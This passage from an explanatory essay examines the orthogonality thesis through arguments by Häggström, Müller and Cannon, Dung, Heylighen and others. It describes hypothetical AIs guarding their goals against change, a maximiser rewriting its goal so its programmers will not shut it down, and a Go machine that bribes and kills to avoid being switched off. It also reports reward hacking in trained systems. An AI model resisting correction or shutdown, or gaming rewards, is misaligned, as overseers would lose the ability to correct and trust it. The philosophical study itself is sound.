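Armstrong claims only to have made the thesis more likely for machines that people could build, not to have proved it. He also considers only which agents could exist and leaves aside how their goals might change.

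### Why a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal

Suppose someone asks a paperclip maximiser to consider preserving ecosystems instead. Häggström (2021) explains in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that it would judge the two goals by which would lead to more paperclips, because it hasn't changed its goal yet. If it switched, its future self would spend its time on forests, so it normally keeps the goal it has. For the same reason, it would try to prevent anyone else from changing its goal. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity and expects it in many agents, even when their terminal goals differ.

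This reasoning doesn't show that paperclips are worth wanting. A young officer devoted to duelling could avoid everyone who might talk him out of it, because he would otherwise fight fewer duels. That would be a sensible way to protect his goal, even if the goal was worthless.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine couldn't see past its narrow view and recognise that ecosystems mattered more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. But an observer could redescribe any change of goal in this way, just as Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any behaviour fits some reward function. Without independent evidence of the machine's original goal, such as its program, the claim that it preserved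 its goal would be true by definition.

### When it would change

Even a genuine paperclip maximiser would sometimes give up its goal. Häggström imagines a more powerful machine that wants to preserve ecosystems, captures the maximiser and can read its program. The captor threatens to smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The maximiser rewrites its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips. Häggström notes that it would apparently refuse if it followed functional decision theory, a controversial theory of choice intended partly to protect agents from blackmail.

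An agent may also change its goal without being threatened in this way. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical paperclip maximiser whose programmers will probably turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would know it would break its promise once it had nothing to fear. It therefore changes its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want.

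The machine could end up making more paperclips by changing its goal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose it would make a million paperclips if it survived with its original goal, but has only a 10 per cent chance of surviving. The expected number is 100,000. If changing its goal would halve its production but raise its chance of survival to 90 per cent, the expected number would be 450,000. Changing its goal would then be the better choice even if only paperclips mattered.

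This works only if the machine needs others to treat it well and they can see at least part of its goal. A machine far more powerful than everyone else would have no such reason to change, while one competing with many equals might give up almost all of its original goal to win their trust. Miller and colleagues treat these cases as counterexamples to a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, on which almost any combination of intelligence and goal is possible in any given environment. The cases don't contradict the weak form, on which each combination is possible in some environment.

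Bostrom gives other exceptions. An agent might want to become compassionate, or might drop part of a goal that took up too much memory and would hardly ever affect its choices. People also let their goals change in ways they can foresee. For example, someone who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have a child, expecting to come to value it for its own sake. In each case the agent changes its goal without first discovering that the old one was stupid.

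### A Go-playing machine that reflects

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think a highly intelligent agent might well discover that its goal is absurd. They criticise an argument that superintelligent machines could wipe out humanity. The argument combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that such machines are a realistic prospect and would escape human control. Müller and Cannon accept both claims, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The orthogonality thesis is true of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of achieving given goals. The second claim concerns general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. People can ask whether their goals are any good and sometimes change them as a result, so Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine with greater general intelligence couldn't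 do the same.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who fear such machines expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet they don't expect it to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that some goals are better than others. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary, because a machine that can think beyond the game about banks and power supplies should also be able to reflect on its goal of winning.

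Häggström agrees that the machine could consider all these thoughts, but considering a claim is different from concluding that it is true. For example, greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leading to more wins at Go", keeping a promise is no better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins, and an intelligent machine wouldn't believe otherwise. If "better" means something unrelated to Go, such as causing less suffering, the machine could agree that sparing humanity would be better and still not care.

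On the objective view, some goals may be better in a way that gives even this machine a reason to change. Häggström accepts that a sufficiently intelligent machine would abandon paperclips for objectively moral goals if there were objective moral truths, if any such machine could learn them, and if anyone who knew them had to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and admits that it would defeat most of his argument. He is sceptical that all three conditions hold but does not rule it out. His *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) had already examined moral realism as a possible weakness of that framework. He also admits that his answer to Lindenfors was somewhat circular, since it assumed that a machine could have paperclips as a stable terminal goal.

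Häggström pictures an agent's goal as a point that moves as the agent revises it. The orthogonality thesis suggests that the point could settle almost anywhere, while the Tall Order suggests that it would always settle in the same place. A third possibility is that it could settle only in a limited number of places. Better reasoning might then rule out paperclips as a goal without leading every agent to the same goal.

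### Whether better reasoning brings better goals

Peter Railton has suggested a reason to expect intelligent agents to have good goals even if they don't discover moral truths by reflection. According to Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Railton thinks that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters morally may depend on each other. Part of his evidence is that psychopaths have cognitive deficits. If he is right, it would be hard to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without impairing its ability to solve other problems. An immoral superintelligence would then be less likely, though Railton doesn't claim it would be impossible.

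Dung replies that understanding morality doesn't entail being motivated by it. A machine could write excellent papers on ethics and have no desire to act on them. This is a good reply if moral sensitivity is only an ability to give the right answers, but it is less convincing if a mind has to care about others to acquire that ability, as children perhaps do. Dung accepts that critics could undermine the orthogonality thesis by showing that some abilities require particular goals, but says these arguments aren't attempts to do so.

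A different argument relies on moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is motivated to do it. If there are moral truths and a superintelligent machine would know them, it seems the machine would be motivated to act morally. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent towards internalism. These figures don't show how many accepted both, and he thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

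Dung also thinks this argument rests on a misunderstanding of internalism. Internalists can accept that a professor of ethics might be completely unmoved by the theories she teaches, but they deny that she is making genuine moral judgements. Similarly, they can accept that a machine could call killing wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. They would conclude that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong. To rescue the argument, a moral realist would have to show that enough intelligence guarantees genuine moral judgement, which does not follow from internalism alone.

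### Whether intelligence can be separated from values

Some critics object to the way the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from values. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that "intelligent" both describes and evaluates, so anyone who defines it has to judge which abilities are desirable. They suggest that intelligence could include the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing. A machine intelligent in this sense could question the goals its designers gave it.

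By that definition, a paperclip maximiser lacks an important part of intelligence. But the choice of definition only affects whether people should call the machine intelligent, not how well it plans or whether it could exist. Bostrom chose his narrower definition because he wanted to predict what different systems would do.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that such a machine couldn't work in practice, because no intelligence could cope with the real world without many values to guide it. A chess player with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, sequences of moves, and ordinary life offers far more possibilities. Living things manage because their values direct their attention to what is relevant, such as food and danger, but a machine that tried to judge every possible action by how many paperclips it would produce could never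 finish.

This is a good objection to the machine in Miles's story, which considers every series of messages it could send. But a paperclip maximiser needs only good plans, not the best possible one. Chess programs can't examine every sequence either, yet they beat the strongest human players because they can estimate which positions are promising. They need a guide to what is relevant, but only to what is relevant to winning. Heylighen could reply that nothing so simple would work outside a game. Even if a machine needed many values to act in the real world, they might not have to be kind ones, since a tyrant can be very good at noticing what matters to his plans.

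Heylighen argues separately that language models, the systems behind chatbots, absorb human values along with human knowledge because they learn to continue text from billions of examples of human writing. A model designing an efficient paperclip factory wouldn't suggest human flesh as a raw material, because its training would make that an extremely implausible continuation. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to these systems.

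He is probably right that the training of language models favours ordinary human values. But he also says developers must teach models to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions or blackmail letters. This suggests a model can learn how to do harm without coming to object firmly enough to helping with it. Even if language models couldn't have the knowledge without the values, engineers might be able to build other kinds of machine that could.

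### Evidence from trained systems

Dung finds some support for the orthogonality thesis in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for certain results. Engineers can use it to train a system to pursue more or less any reward, provided that the rewards aren't too rare. Systems trained to play video games often find ways to collect rewards without playing as intended, and may become extremely skilful at something pointless, such as moving in circles indefinitely.

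The reward is not necessarily the system's terminal goal, since a system could learn to pursue something else that happened to bring rewards during training. Dung also leaves open whether an equally wide variety of rewards could produce a system that can handle many complex real-world tasks. If not, broad ability might restrict an agent's goals in a way that skill at one game does not.

Researchers can study the preferences of language models more directly by giving them choices. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and tested how well a utility function fitted their answers. They reported that more capable models had preferences that were more coherent and more like one another's. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell questioned how much surveys of models'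 values reveal, after finding that the answers were very sensitive to how the questions were presented.

Even if preferences become more coherent as models become more capable, they need not become better, since the preferences of Rawls's grass counter are coherent too. Growing similarity between models' preferences would be more interesting, because it might mean that capable models tend to discover which goals are worth having. But similar training could explain it equally well, since developers train models on much of the same human writing and reward them for similar kinds of helpfulness. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to compare equally capable models with very different training.

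If all the models in such a comparison ended up with sensible goals, that would be evidence that capable systems tend to have them, at least when people train them by similar methods. It wouldn't show that nobody could build a highly intelligent machine that wanted only stamps. A single such machine would show that it was possible, even if almost every other intelligent machine had a more sensible goal.
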